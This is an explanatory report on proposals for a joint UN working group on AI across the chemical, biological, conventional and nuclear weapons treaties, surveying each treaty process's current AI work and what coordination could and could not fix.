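# A joint UN working group on AI across the chemical, biological, conventional and nuclear weapons treaties

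## The four treaties and the idea of a joint working group

Four multilateral treaties contain most of the international rules on the weapons that artificial intelligence (AI) now affects. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) each ban a whole class of weapon. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts particular arms such as mines and incendiaries, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) limits the spread of nuclear weapons. The countries legally bound by a treaty, called its states parties, carry it out through meetings, expert groups and permanent staff, which together make up the treaty process. AI has come up in all four processes, mostly in separate discussions. Since about 2023, diplomats, researchers and UN advisers have suggested bringing some of this work together. A joint working group would be a body in which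 two or more of the treaty processes work on one subject together.

### What each treaty does

*Disarmament Fora and Processes* (2025), an orientation course guide from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), lists what each treaty covers and who supports it. The decision rules below come from the treaties and their parties' practice.

| Treaty | What it bans or limits | Who serves it | Who inspects | How its parties decide |
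|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWC (1993) | Development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), The Hague | OPCW inspectors | Consensus first, then a two-thirds vote |
| BWC (1972) | Development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons | A small support unit, Geneva | Nobody | Consensus in practice |
| CCW (1980) | Weapons that its separate protocols name | A small support unit inside the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), Geneva | Nobody | Consensus |
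| NPT (1968) | Spread of nuclear weapons beyond five recognised states | No secretariat of its own; UN staff in New York service its meetings | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), Vienna | Consensus in practice |

The CWC has by far the strongest verification system. Its parties declare their chemical weapons and the industrial plants that handle certain chemicals, and OPCW inspectors visit the sites to check. The OPCW has overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile, according to *Leaders wrestle with a potent mix* (2024), an article on the defence news site C4ISRNET. The ban covers any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, whether or not it is listed, so it would cover a new one designed by an AI model. Inspections rely more on lists and declarations, so an inspector may have no reason to look for such a chemical.

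The BWC's ban is equally broad, but the treaty has almost no means of verifying or enforcing it. A few people in Geneva prepare the meetings and collect the reports that parties send in about their laboratories. Governments spent much of the 1990s negotiating an inspection protocol, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) attributes the American rejection of a proposed verification method to concern about proprietary information. A party that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

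The CCW is a framework convention with general provisions, and its restrictions are in protocols, each covering one kind of weapon. A government that joins must accept at least two protocols and may decline the others. Parties can add a protocol when a new weapon appears, as they did for blinding lasers in 1995, which is largely why talks on autonomous weapons came to be held under the CCW. The CCW mostly regulates how armed forces use weapons, whereas the CWC and BWC ban possessing chemical and biological weapons.

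The NPT is closer to a bargain. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China), which agree to negotiate disarmament. The other parties give up nuclear weapons and keep a right to peaceful nuclear energy. The IAEA, which is older than the treaty, accounts for these parties' uranium and plutonium to check that they do not divert it to weapons. The treaty gives IAEA inspectors no authority over the five states' warheads or over the computers and communications through which leaders would order their use.

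Consensus means that a decision passes only if no participating state objects. This rule limited what the CCW's review conference could agree in November 2026. Seven countries had proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook for autonomous weapons. After a week of talks, the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and left open whether it would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The NPT's rules allow a vote as a last resort, but its parties have never adopted a final document that way, and their review conference in May 2026 ended without consensus. The UN General Assembly works by vote. In October 2026 its First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security, voted 150 to 7 for a resolution that refers to the NPT failure, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*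 (2026).

The CWC also differs in how its parties make decisions. If consensus fails at their annual conference, the chair must wait 24 hours and try again, after which two thirds of those present and voting can decide. The parties used this rule in 2021 to suspend Syria's voting rights. In the other three processes, one government can, in practice, keep the parties from joining any joint group.

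### Why the UN cannot instruct them

None of these bodies is a department of the United Nations. The OPCW and the IAEA are international organisations, each with its own founding treaty, member states, governing council, budget and director-general. Agreements dating from 1957 for the IAEA and 2000 for the OPCW recognise their independence and commit them to cooperate with the UN. UN staff run the conference services for BWC, CCW and NPT meetings, but they work for the states parties, and only the states parties can open a new subject or give an expert group a new task.

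The CCW is again the clearest case. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations on autonomous weapons, and the parties let it pass. The General Assembly has no more power over them than he does. According to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), its First Committee has no role in deciding the future of the CCW's group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons. Many of the same governments sit in both.

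The Security Council is a partial exception, because its decisions can bind UN member states. Even so, when it wanted the IAEA to inspect Iraq's nuclear sites in 1991, it requested that the agency's director-general do so. A General Assembly resolution has less force. It can create a group and invite the OPCW and the IAEA to send people, but it cannot make them attend or share their files.

### Three ways AI enters

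Much talk of "AI and weapons" runs together three matters that fall to different people.

Bajema and Zarka (2025), in *Revolution or Evolution*, spent a year asking specialists how much AI might help someone make a weapon. After a literature review and preliminary interviews, they sent out a survey of about 150 questions, then reviewed the findings with experts at a workshop. Most of the core questions drew between 17 and 53 answers. The experts widely agreed that software can already help predict how toxic a molecule will be. A majority thought AI could help enhance a pathogen if good data existed. Nuclear design seemed harder to speed up because the critical data are secret. Respondents generally thought that AI speeds up the work of people who already have skill, money and a laboratory, and does much less for beginners, who still lack hands-on knowledge.

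The study is careful, but it measures opinion, mostly American and allied, and models have improved quickly since. Bajema and Zarka themselves warned that the assessment could change fast. Their finding is still relevant to a joint group because the most immediate risks they identified, help with planning an attack and with spreading disinformation around it, were the same for all three kinds of weapon. A general-purpose AI model, one that does many kinds of task, can assist both a chemist and a microbiologist, and no single treaty process covers both fields.

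AI may also be part of a weapon or of its command system. The usual example is the autonomous weapon, commonly described as a system that can "identify, select and engage targets without human intervention" (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*). The CCW group calls its subject lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), but its members have not agreed on a definition. Some want the term to apply only to weapons that perform all three functions. Most think that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that adding "identify" would narrow the group's work. Military AI also includes software that only recommends targets to an officer, which *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues, 2025) describes. Lawyers disagree on whether the legal reviews that many states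 must give new weapons cover such software.

Nuclear command and control also belongs under this heading. It consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures through which leaders order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control over these systems. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, four of the five nuclear-weapon states, voted against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The NPT, which dates from 1968, does not cover command systems.

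Finally, AI may help inspectors. The Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters, which advises the Secretary-General, considered how software could track weapons stocks and monitor nuclear arsenals by reading satellite images, according to the United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2025). *Building an integrated and enduring WMD RT community of practice*, a paper from the British conference centre Wilton Park, reports that the IAEA has held workshops on using AI in its inspections. The BWC and the CCW have no inspectors, which leaves fewer possible partners for this work.

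No single AI problem is common to all four treaties. AI help in making weapons concerns the CWC, the BWC and the NPT. Autonomous weapons and command software concern the CCW and the nuclear powers, though a drone with a chemical sprayer would concern the OPCW too. Members of a group on "AI" in general would have little to discuss with one another for much of the agenda, so a designer does better to start with one of these three matters and identify the treaties it affects.

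### Who has proposed joint work

An early version of the idea came from Simon Cleobury, a former British disarmament diplomat at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP). In GCSP's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2023), Cleobury wrote that the simplest option would be to bring all the discussions "under one roof". Ideally, a new body would let governments talk to each other with companies and civil society present, review the science, and send recommendations for regulation to the appropriate forum. Cleobury acknowledged that many diplomats would say they do not need another body, and that governments might prefer to keep each subject under its own treaty. Cleobury thought the General Assembly was a more realistic home than the Conference on Disarmament, the standing negotiating forum in Geneva, where agreement on anything is difficult.

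The United Nations' interim report *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2024) describes a growing need for "systematic analysis" of how new science relates to arms control. One board member, D. B. Venkatesh Varma, urged colleagues to study how technologies interact as well as each one alone. The final United Nations report of July 2025 comes closest to an official proposal for a joint working group. Its tenth recommendation is that the Secretary-General facilitate regular meetings among the chairs of the scientific advisory bodies of the various disarmament bodies. The board also considered a permanent UN body to monitor science and technology, but decided that the idea needed more discussion.

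Others have called for cooperation without saying much about its form. Weber and Parthemore (2024), in *Prospects for Operationalizing UN Charter Article 26*, urged governments to keep the existing treaties strong and to add "layers of cooperative measures to fill gaps" across them. Bajema and Zarka recommended communities of interest drawn from industry, universities, governments and civil society. The Global Governance Forum's *Weapons Governance* goes further and calls for a "systemic, consolidated" approach to arms control as a whole, with AI as one reason among several.

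Not everyone who worries about AI wants work that spans several treaties. Emad Kiyaei and Animesh Roul, speaking for a coalition of non-governmental organisations at the CWC's annual conference in November 2025, asked only for action within the OPCW's own framework, such as better detection tools and money for civil society. They did not ask for a joint body (Kiyaei and Roul (2025), *NGO Statement on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Chemical Weapons*). According to the *Chair's summary* (2025) of the UN Disarmament Commission, a deliberative body open to all member states, delegations insisted that the commission should not duplicate other processes and should respect their mandates, meaning the decisions that create those processes and define their tasks.

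Military AI is the subject on which governments have come closest to a shared forum. In June 2026 they met in Geneva for informal exchanges that the General Assembly had mandated, and Just Security reported that most of those present wanted a new UN process open to every state. Many saw an open-ended working group (OEWG), which any member state may join, as the obvious form. The United States stayed away, and Russia insisted on consensus. An OEWG on military AI would serve at most part of the purpose of a joint working group, because it would not cover civilian uses, such as a chatbot that helps a terrorist synthesize a chemical or biological agent.

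The four treaties have no joint working group on AI, and none of these proposals asks for exactly that. The German foreign ministry held a conference on AI and weapons of mass destruction in Berlin in June 2024, with the OPCW's director-general as keynote speaker, according to OPCW (2025). Later that year, officials from several disarmament agencies discussed AI together on the margins of the First Committee, according to GovConExec's *Disarmament Organizations List Benefits, Concerns Over Access to AI, Other Emerging Technologies*. Neither event created a standing body.

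### Staff, experts or governments

"Joint working group" can mean three different things, and the names of existing bodies are a poor guide to their membership. The OPCW's Temporary Working Group on AI consisted of 15 experts. The BWC's working group consists of governments, as does the CCW's group of governmental experts, despite its name.

A staff-level group would bring together officials from the OPCW, the IAEA, UNODA and the support units. There is a precedent in counter-terrorism. In *Leveraging competencies and expertise across international organizations in support of global peace*, McGrath describes inter-agency workshops that the OPCW convened under a UN counter-terrorism compact, which included officials of the organisation that monitors nuclear tests. Officials can compare methods and warn each other, but they cannot commit the governments they work for.

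A group of experts would assess the science. The advisory board's meeting of chairs is the modest version of this, but a treaty process needs a scientific body before it can send a chair. The OPCW has had one for years. Cleobury thought NPT parties were unlikely ever to create one, so the nuclear seat would probably go to someone from the IAEA, who could speak with authority about nuclear material but could say little about command systems.

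The three forms of joint working group need very different approval. Heads of secretariats can often start staff cooperation under their existing powers. An expert group needs a sponsor, such as the Secretary-General or a treaty's governing body. A group of governments, the only form that could negotiate a rule, needs a decision by states. If it is to represent the treaties themselves, it needs a decision in each of the four treaty processes, and a single government can block that decision in three of them.

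## What each treaty process already does about AI

By early December 2026, the four treaty processes had reached very different points on AI. Experts working under the CWC had finished a study of AI and made 16 recommendations. BWC parties were still arguing over the design of a body that could write such a study. CCW parties had discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade and had just extended the talks by two years. NPT parties had no agreed text on AI.

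### The CWC: a finished study

The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board is a panel of independent experts that advises the director-general. According to OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), its members were following the growth of chemical databases by 2012, devoted a section of a 2018 report to big data and AI, and held a workshop on AI in chemistry in June 2022. In 2023 they urged the OPCW to watch machine learning closely for both opportunities and dangers. Ten outside specialists met OPCW staff in April 2024, and a conference in Rabat that October drew 190 participants from 46 states parties. By then the director-general, Fernando Arias, had announced a Temporary Working Group on AI, a subgroup of the board with a fixed term and a written list of questions.

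The group's 15 members came from 14 states parties and included board members, academics and people from technology and chemical companies. They worked from 1 January to 31 December 2025 under Catharina Müller-Buschbaum, a board member. They met twice in The Hague and once in Shanghai, with video calls in between, and heard 26 presentations, half of them from invited outsiders. The European Union and the United States helped pay for the work, and China hosted the Shanghai meeting.

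That set of backers is unusual because the United States supported this study but stayed away from the Geneva exchanges on military AI in June 2026. One likely reason for its support is that the study could not commit any government to anything. OPCW's *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a set of slides on the results, describes the group's analysis as purely scientific and leaves political questions to the director-general and the states parties.

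In discussing the dangers, the group paid most attention to how much skill it takes to make a toxic chemical. Making one has always required experience that no manual contains, as well as ingredients and equipment. The group found that AI software can now do some of the planning, which reduces the time and expertise it takes. Ingredients and equipment remain obstacles. To this extent the finding agrees with Bajema and Zarka's survey, whose respondents thought that AI mainly helps people who already have skill and a laboratory.

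The group was less sure that hands-on skill would remain an obstacle. Some companies now run cloud laboratories, where robots carry out experiments that customers submit over the internet. The group cited a count of 15 such organisations by RAND, an American research institute. In a self-driving laboratory, software also chooses the next experiment based on the results of the last one. Both kinds of laboratory automate some work that used to require a trained chemist's skill. The group expected such systems to spread as they become more modular and easier to buy, but one review it consulted judged their long-term path hard to predict because of cost, intellectual property and safety concerns. Cloud laboratories can also keep digital records of every experiment, which might help investigators, depending on how the owners design and govern the laboratories.

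The group warned that automation could change the traditional signs of chemical weapons activity. OPCW inspectors visit plants that governments have declared. If a designer works in one country and the robots are in another, neither site would necessarily look much like a weapons programme.

The group agreed its 16 recommendations by consensus and sorted them into five areas.

| Area | What the group recommended | Whose help the OPCW would need |
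|---|---|---|
| Continued monitoring (2) | Keep reviewing AI as it develops; follow automated laboratories and learn to evaluate them | Academic and industrial developers |
| Outreach and engagement (4) | Strengthen ties with UN bodies and others; keep a list of companies that sell AI tools for planning synthesis; build partnerships with AI developers, chemists and journals; write a list of indicators of AI misuse | UN bodies, companies, publishers, national experts |
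| Verification (3) | Build software that helps staff process states' declarations; look for other uses of AI in inspections; develop models that identify chemicals from instrument readings | The laboratories that the OPCW has approved to analyse samples |
| Organisational readiness and training (5) | Hire AI specialists; train inspectors in simulated environments; simulate plants and incidents; build a secure internal chatbot; use AI to anticipate new chemical threats | Mainly money |
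| Capacity building (2) | Teach states parties about AI, its misuse and data management; pair states that are advanced in AI with others that are not | States parties |

The first recommendation is that the OPCW continue monitoring AI through staff assessments, expert meetings, focus groups of the advisory board or some mixture, because the members had concluded that no single study with an end date could be enough. They also noted that many important AI breakthroughs happen outside chemistry, which makes them hard for any chemical agency to follow. Officials in the BWC's support unit and nuclear inspectors in Vienna have a similar problem in their own fields, and all three would need to read much of the same material. This is a good argument for sharing the work, but the group did not make it and proposed that the OPCW monitor AI on its own behalf.

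The list of misuse indicators would help national authorities recognise when someone is using AI to get around the convention, whether on purpose or through ignorance. The group's examples include acquiring toxic chemicals without a legitimate reason and sending unusual patterns of queries to a chemistry platform. A customs service or chemicals regulator may be able to see a purchase, but normally only the company that runs the platform can see the queries. The CWC places its obligations on governments, so the OPCW has no right to ask a software company for its records. The group's answer was to contact the vendors, tell them about the convention and encourage them to govern their products more actively. It left the list to future workshops with experts from states parties.

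In its recommendation on UN bodies, the group called for stronger relationships with organisations whose work fits the OPCW's mandate, but it named no partner and proposed no joint body. The group said the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. It thought the organisation could still help, for instance by contributing to certification standards, and should join discussions of AI governance where chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear issues arise, though it did not expect the OPCW to attend every such forum. Regular meetings with staff from the IAEA or UNODA would carry out this recommendation. A joint body that set rules for AI companies would go beyond what the group had in mind.

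Expert recommendations do not take effect automatically. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (10 March 2026), Arias told the 41 governments that oversee the organisation's daily work that the study was already on the OPCW website. It still needed formal adoption by the advisory board and then his endorsement. TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* reported that Sabrina Dallafior, a Swiss diplomat, took over from Arias in July.

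The states parties held their annual conference from 23 to 27 November 2026, almost a year after the group had finished. The opening sessions dealt mainly with the budget and elections. In its *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, the UK said that AI could support scientific analysis and might also change the risks of proliferation. It urged governments to use the time before the next review conference, in 2028, to make sure that the OPCW's staff and verification tools could keep up. It welcomed recent decisions on the 2027 budget and on the analysis of toxins, and did not mention any decision on the 16 recommendations.

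A year earlier, in *Agenda Item 21* (2025), South Korea had spoken of the "dual nature" of AI and praised the advisory board's attention to it. The two speeches make much the same general point, although the experts published 16 concrete proposals in the meantime.

Money is part of the explanation. Dallafior told the November conference that member states had not paid about €20 million, roughly a quarter of the 2026 budget. She had asked every division to pause operational activities from 1 December, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026). Hiring data scientists and building custom software is expensive. Monitoring AI, writing a list of indicators and talking to other organisations cost much less, so these recommendations are the most likely to go ahead soon. They also overlap most with the work of the other treaties.

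The decision on toxins also directly concerns the BWC. In February 2026 five European governments announced that someone had poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny with epibatidine, a South American frog toxin that chemists can also synthesise. Arias replied that the CWC covers such a poisoning whether the toxin comes from a frog or a laboratory. He told the Executive Council that this does not prevent governments from also dealing with the case under the BWC. An AI tool that helped someone design toxins would likewise concern both treaties, but only the CWC has a scientific body to consider it.

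### The BWC: a science body still on paper

Nobody in the BWC process has the job of studying AI. The parties took a step towards changing this at their Ninth Review Conference in 2022, when they set up a Working Group on strengthening the convention. The group is open to all parties and covers seven topics: cooperation and assistance, scientific and technological developments, confidence-building and transparency, compliance and verification, national implementation, help for countries under biological attack, and the convention's institutions and finances. Delegates discuss AI under scientific and technological developments.

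The 2022 conference also took two decisions, quoted in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), to "develop with a view to establishing" one mechanism to support international cooperation and another to review science and technology and advise the parties on it. This wording committed governments to designing both mechanisms but left the decision to create them for later. A scientific mechanism could take up AI straight away, but until one exists the parties have no regular channel for receiving technical assessments of AI.

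The Working Group's chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, took the OPCW's advisory board as his model for the mechanism. *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025), from CBW Events, a website that follows the meetings day by day, describes how Meyer showed delegates a chart of the mechanism's reporting powers, which he had based on those of the OPCW board. The OPCW's experts advise a director-general, who can publish a response and instruct staff to act, but the BWC has no director-general, so its experts would answer directly to governments.

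Delegates then discussed what "consensus" should mean when the mechanism reports. The definition matters for AI because, if every expert must agree to every sentence, one expert whose government dislikes a finding can keep it out. If reports can set out disagreements, governments will receive the finding and can judge it for themselves. The rule would also determine what a BWC representative could bring to a meeting with scientists from the other treaties.

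In 2024 the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of the world's science academies, simulated a BWC advisory process and asked participants to consider how AI might affect biosecurity and international cooperation. After a general discussion and work in two groups, the participants informally endorsed a report but did not try to write recommendations (InterAcademy Partnership, 2024). The exercise is decent evidence that a mixed group of experts can discuss AI in a BWC setting and agree on an account of the discussion, but it could not test whether they would still agree when their governments had something to lose.

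Negotiations on the new mechanisms moved slowly through 2026. At its eighth session, in February, the Working Group was working through a draft decision paragraph by paragraph. A Russian delegate called this a "first reading", which would have left the whole text open, and Meyer firmly rejected the description, according to CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026). The delegates agreed a paragraph on expanding the convention's support unit but left the numbers of new staff blank (CBW Events, 2026). Those numbers matter because the small unit would have to serve the new mechanisms.

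The ninth session, from 17 to 21 August, spent much of its time in small informal groups and adopted only a procedural report. A revised draft with the session's edits went out on 27 August, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The tenth and last session runs for five days in Geneva from 7 December 2026, according to the UN's *Session Program*. The next review conference is due by the end of 2027.

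The delay has little to do with AI. Many developing countries want the cooperation mechanism, which would help them obtain biotechnology for peaceful purposes, at least as much as other countries want the scientific one. Neither side has reason to let the other get its mechanism first. Including a BWC scientific adviser in a joint group therefore depends on a deal over technology transfer, staff numbers and money.

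Informal work has continued. On 20 and 21 August, UNIDIR and the BWC's support unit held two discussions, open to people from outside government, on scientific advice and on tools that might support the convention (UNIDIR, 2026). The discussions show that the support unit can organise technical work on new technology without waiting for the parties to create a mechanism. Such meetings can inform delegates but have no standing to advise the parties formally.

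In September 2025, President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would pioneer an AI system to verify compliance with the BWC. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026), by three researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found that such ideas remained largely untested and in some cases politically contentious. It also looked for more modest uses. A government could use software to check its own annual report for inconsistencies before submitting it. A laboratory regulator could use it to compare inventories, access logs and equipment records, which inspectors now do largely by hand and which fell behind in several countries during the COVID-19 pandemic. As of March 2026, nobody had used such tools for BWC reporting.

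Several of Smith and colleagues' examples are plausible because they come from sectors that already use AI, such as pharmaceutical manufacturing. But drug companies are legally required to keep good records, and regulators check them. Under the BWC, software can examine only what governments choose to report, and many do not submit the annual reports at all. The SIPRI researchers recommended that the parties create a regular space within the BWC for exchanging experience of these tools, and that they draw on other forums without setting up parallel standards. That is close to an argument for staff-level cooperation with an agency like the OPCW, which is considering similar software for its own declarations.

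### The CCW: two more years to "elaborate"

The CCW is the only one of the four treaties under which governments are drafting rules for weapons that may use AI. These rules concern autonomous weapons, which are defined by the fact that the person who switches one on may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. This subject only partly overlaps with AI. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that some autonomous weapons do not rely on AI, and that a drone may be full of software while a human operator makes every decision about targets.

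Governments began informal talks on autonomous weapons in 2014, and the CCW's group of governmental experts (GGE) has met on the subject since 2017. In 2023 the parties asked the group to formulate elements of a possible instrument, without prejudging whether it would be a treaty, and to report to the 2026 review conference. The group reached consensus on the elements in September 2026 and left their legal nature open. Human Rights Watch judged in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that the elements could serve as the basis for negotiations. Although the elements are not binding, agreeing on a list of things to regulate was an advance, because for years the GGE's reports had recorded little more than general principles.

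The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with 128 parties and several rival plans. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Campaigners wanted a one-year mandate. The United States suggested five years, and France sought support for a mix of binding provisions and voluntary measures, as HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* reported before the conference ended.

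None of these plans came up for discussion on the first morning, because Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society organisations, take part in the debate. Without an agenda, the formal meeting stopped before noon. Six hours later the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, was still trying to resolve the dispute, and he moved the consultations behind closed doors for the following day, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. The Russian delegates accused the EU of irresponsible behaviour, as Infobae's *Rusia bloqueó una iniciativa de la ONU para regular el uso* (2026) reported, and promised Thöni their full and constructive support. Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its own alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine.

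The parties continued to meet informally. HeadTopics reported that by Thursday the Russian delegation was asking for changes to the draft final report, including to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons. Because the conference worked by consensus, the parties had to respond to each request. The conference was due to finish on Friday evening but ended early on Saturday, 21 November.

Some delegations would not accept the verb "negotiate" in the final agreement, Thöni told reporters, so the participants chose another, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Most English-language reports used "elaborate". Yeni Şafak, which drew on the French-speaking Swiss broadcaster RTS, used "develop", probably because the French *élaborer* can mean either. Over the next two years the GGE will work on an instrument and recommend its legal form,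 including whether it should become a binding protocol to the convention, A News reported after the conference. Thöni expected the work to separate the weapons that governments can prohibit under the laws of war from those that they can only regulate.

A government that agrees to "negotiate" accepts that it is working towards an agreement, which in disarmament diplomacy usually means a treaty. The word "elaborate" lets a government help write a text while denying that it has accepted that goal. It doesn't rule out a treaty, though. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which the Assembly adopted five years later. But that mandate named a convention from the start, and the Assembly could have adopted the text by vote despite some governments' objections. The CCW's parties have left the form of their text open, and any one of them can still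 block a protocol in 2028.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and stressed that binding rules were still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate, noting that 163 states had called for negotiations in the General Assembly's First Committee a month before. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called the outcome a "watered-down mandate".

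The new mandate goes further than the old one, since the group moves from listing elements to writing an instrument. But the conference did not settle whether the rules will bind governments, a question that has divided them for a decade. Nakamitsu also regretted that procedural disagreements had prevented the parties' usual review of how governments were carrying out the convention, at a time of growing conflict and rising civilian casualties.

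The CCW's work largely leaves out intelligence analysis, cyber operations and software that only advises an officer. The two-year mandate also limits what a joint group could usefully do in this area. Governments that have argued over a single verb will not welcome a second body that discusses the same weapons under different rules. Governments that wanted more from the CCW might welcome it for that reason.

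The dispute over observers is a more immediate warning. The EU and the campaign groups had come only to speak and had no right to block a decision, but the argument over their presence still took up at least the first day of the conference. In a joint group of governments, officials from the OPCW or the IAEA would probably also be observers, and any government that wanted to slow the group down could object to their presence too.

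The membership of these meetings also overlaps heavily. Meyer, who chairs the BWC's Working Group, also spoke for Brazil at the CCW conference, where he complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. Many countries rely on one ambassador and a small staff in Geneva for both treaties. For these countries, a joint group could reduce duplicated work or just add another week of meetings.

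### The NPT and the IAEA: no common text, but working software

The NPT's parties met in New York in April and May 2026 for their five-yearly review but failed to agree on a final document, as they had in 2015 and 2022. As a result, nothing in the conference's drafts, including on AI in nuclear command and control, became an agreed commitment.

A failure of this kind does more damage under the NPT than under the other treaties. The CCW's group of experts can resume work after a disappointing conference, and the OPCW has permanent staff. Between review conferences, NPT parties have only preparatory meetings, which deal mostly with the next conference. In 2023 a working group met in Vienna to improve the review process, but it could not agree on recommendations either. The treaty has no scientific advisers or expert group, so the parties have nobody to refer AI questions to.

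AI could come into the NPT through Article VI or Article III. Article VI contains the promise to negotiate disarmament. Diplomats usually discuss nuclear command systems alongside it as a matter of "risk reduction", meaning measures that make it less likely that someone will use nuclear weapons by accident or misjudgement. These systems belong to a few governments that guard them closely. Article III requires the non-nuclear parties to accept inspections, known as safeguards, by the IAEA, which has hundreds of inspectors and a large archive of data.

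The nuclear-weapon states have made some promises about command systems outside any treaty. In a working paper for the 2022 review conference, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to keep humans in control of all actions critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control that decision. France, the United Kingdom and the United States nevertheless voted against the General Assembly's resolution on the subject in December 2025.

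The difference is partly that a government that makes its own promise also judges whether it has kept it. A promise that a human will take the final decision also does not settle what software may do beforehand, such as sorting warnings from satellites and radar or summarising intelligence for a leader who has only minutes to decide. A president who acts on a mistaken machine summary is still formally in control. Working out which of these uses are dangerous would need people who know the systems, and the governments that employ such people have so far kept the discussion among themselves.

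Under its safeguards agreements, the IAEA places cameras in nuclear facilities and later reviews the recordings to check that nobody has moved nuclear material without telling it. Most of the images show nothing of interest, and older review software flags any change in the scene, even a worker walking past. The IAEA has been developing machine-learning tools that recognise relevant objects, such as the containers used to move spent fuel, so that inspectors can go straight to the images that matter. Its analysts have also explored using machine learning to sort open-source information and find changes in satellite photographs.

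The IAEA did not need permission from an NPT review conference to use this software, because its inspectors already had the right to review the images. The software changes how quickly they can do it. Inspectors still draw the conclusions, and they need to, because a finding that material is missing can end up before the Security Council. Overlooking one container among thousands of images would do more harm than raising too many false alarms, so the agency has to test its tools mainly for what they miss.

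The OPCW's experts proposed something very similar, software that turns declarations into searchable data, looks for inconsistencies and leaves the decision to a human expert. They also suggested using AI to analyse satellite images to help prepare inspections. Chemists and nuclear inspectors work with different evidence but face much the same engineering problems: training a model on confidential records, keeping it off the open internet, and showing sceptical governments that it works.

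## Deciding which gaps coordination could close

The OPCW and the IAEA could save time by working on those engineering problems together, but almost any form of cooperation can cut duplicated work. Advocates of a joint working group usually also hope to close gaps between the treaties, where stopping a dangerous use of AI might be nobody's job. Whether a group could close such a gap depends on what is missing.

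### A test for a claimed gap

A rule is missing if no norm applies to the conduct of concern. Information is missing if a norm applies but the people who carry it out lack the facts they need. A participant is missing if a state or company that matters is outside the arrangement. Enforcement is missing if nobody can check what is happening or act on it.

Most real problems combine several of these, so it helps to imagine the repairs one after another:

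1. Suppose that each treaty process knew everything the other three know. If the problem would then go away, only information was missing.
2. Suppose that the absent states and companies also joined and shared what they know. If that would be enough, a participant was missing.
3. Suppose that somebody could also inspect and impose penalties. If that would be enough, enforcement was missing.
4. If the problem would survive all of this because the conduct is lawful, a rule is missing.

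Toxins make a good trial run because the CWC and the BWC both ban them as weapons. The CWC also lists two, ricin and saxitoxin, in the schedule with its strictest controls. The rules already covered the Navalny poisoning, and Russia belongs to both treaties.

Suppose a laboratory used an AI tool to design a new toxin as a weapon. If the OPCW's scientific board assessed the tool, nobody would be responsible for passing its assessment to BWC parties. Staff could fix that in a few weeks. CWC parties could also ask for a short-notice inspection of the laboratory, which BWC parties cannot do, and more contact between staff would not give them that power. A joint group could record in advance that both treaties apply to such a case, though governments would still choose which procedures to use.

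### What a coordinating body can do by itself

A coordinating body can help people share information they already have and avoid duplicating work. It cannot create an obligation, bring in a government that prefers to stay out, or give anyone the right to enter a building. If a rule is missing, states have to adopt one in a treaty or in national law. If a participant is missing, it has to join, or its home government has to regulate it. Closing an enforcement gap requires new powers and usually new money.

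Some people expect more than this, including Cleobury, who hoped that a shared review of the science would lead the right forum to make rules. The CCW's record is discouraging. Its parties have had expert briefings on autonomous weapons for more than a decade, yet in 2025 they still disagreed over whether to keep the word "lethal" in their description of the subject. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on it. Most others wanted to drop it, partly because a weapon that only injures people or damages objects might otherwise escape the rules. Bruun and colleagues traced these apparently technical disputes to governments' interests in how much a future instrument would cover, so better information would not have settled them.

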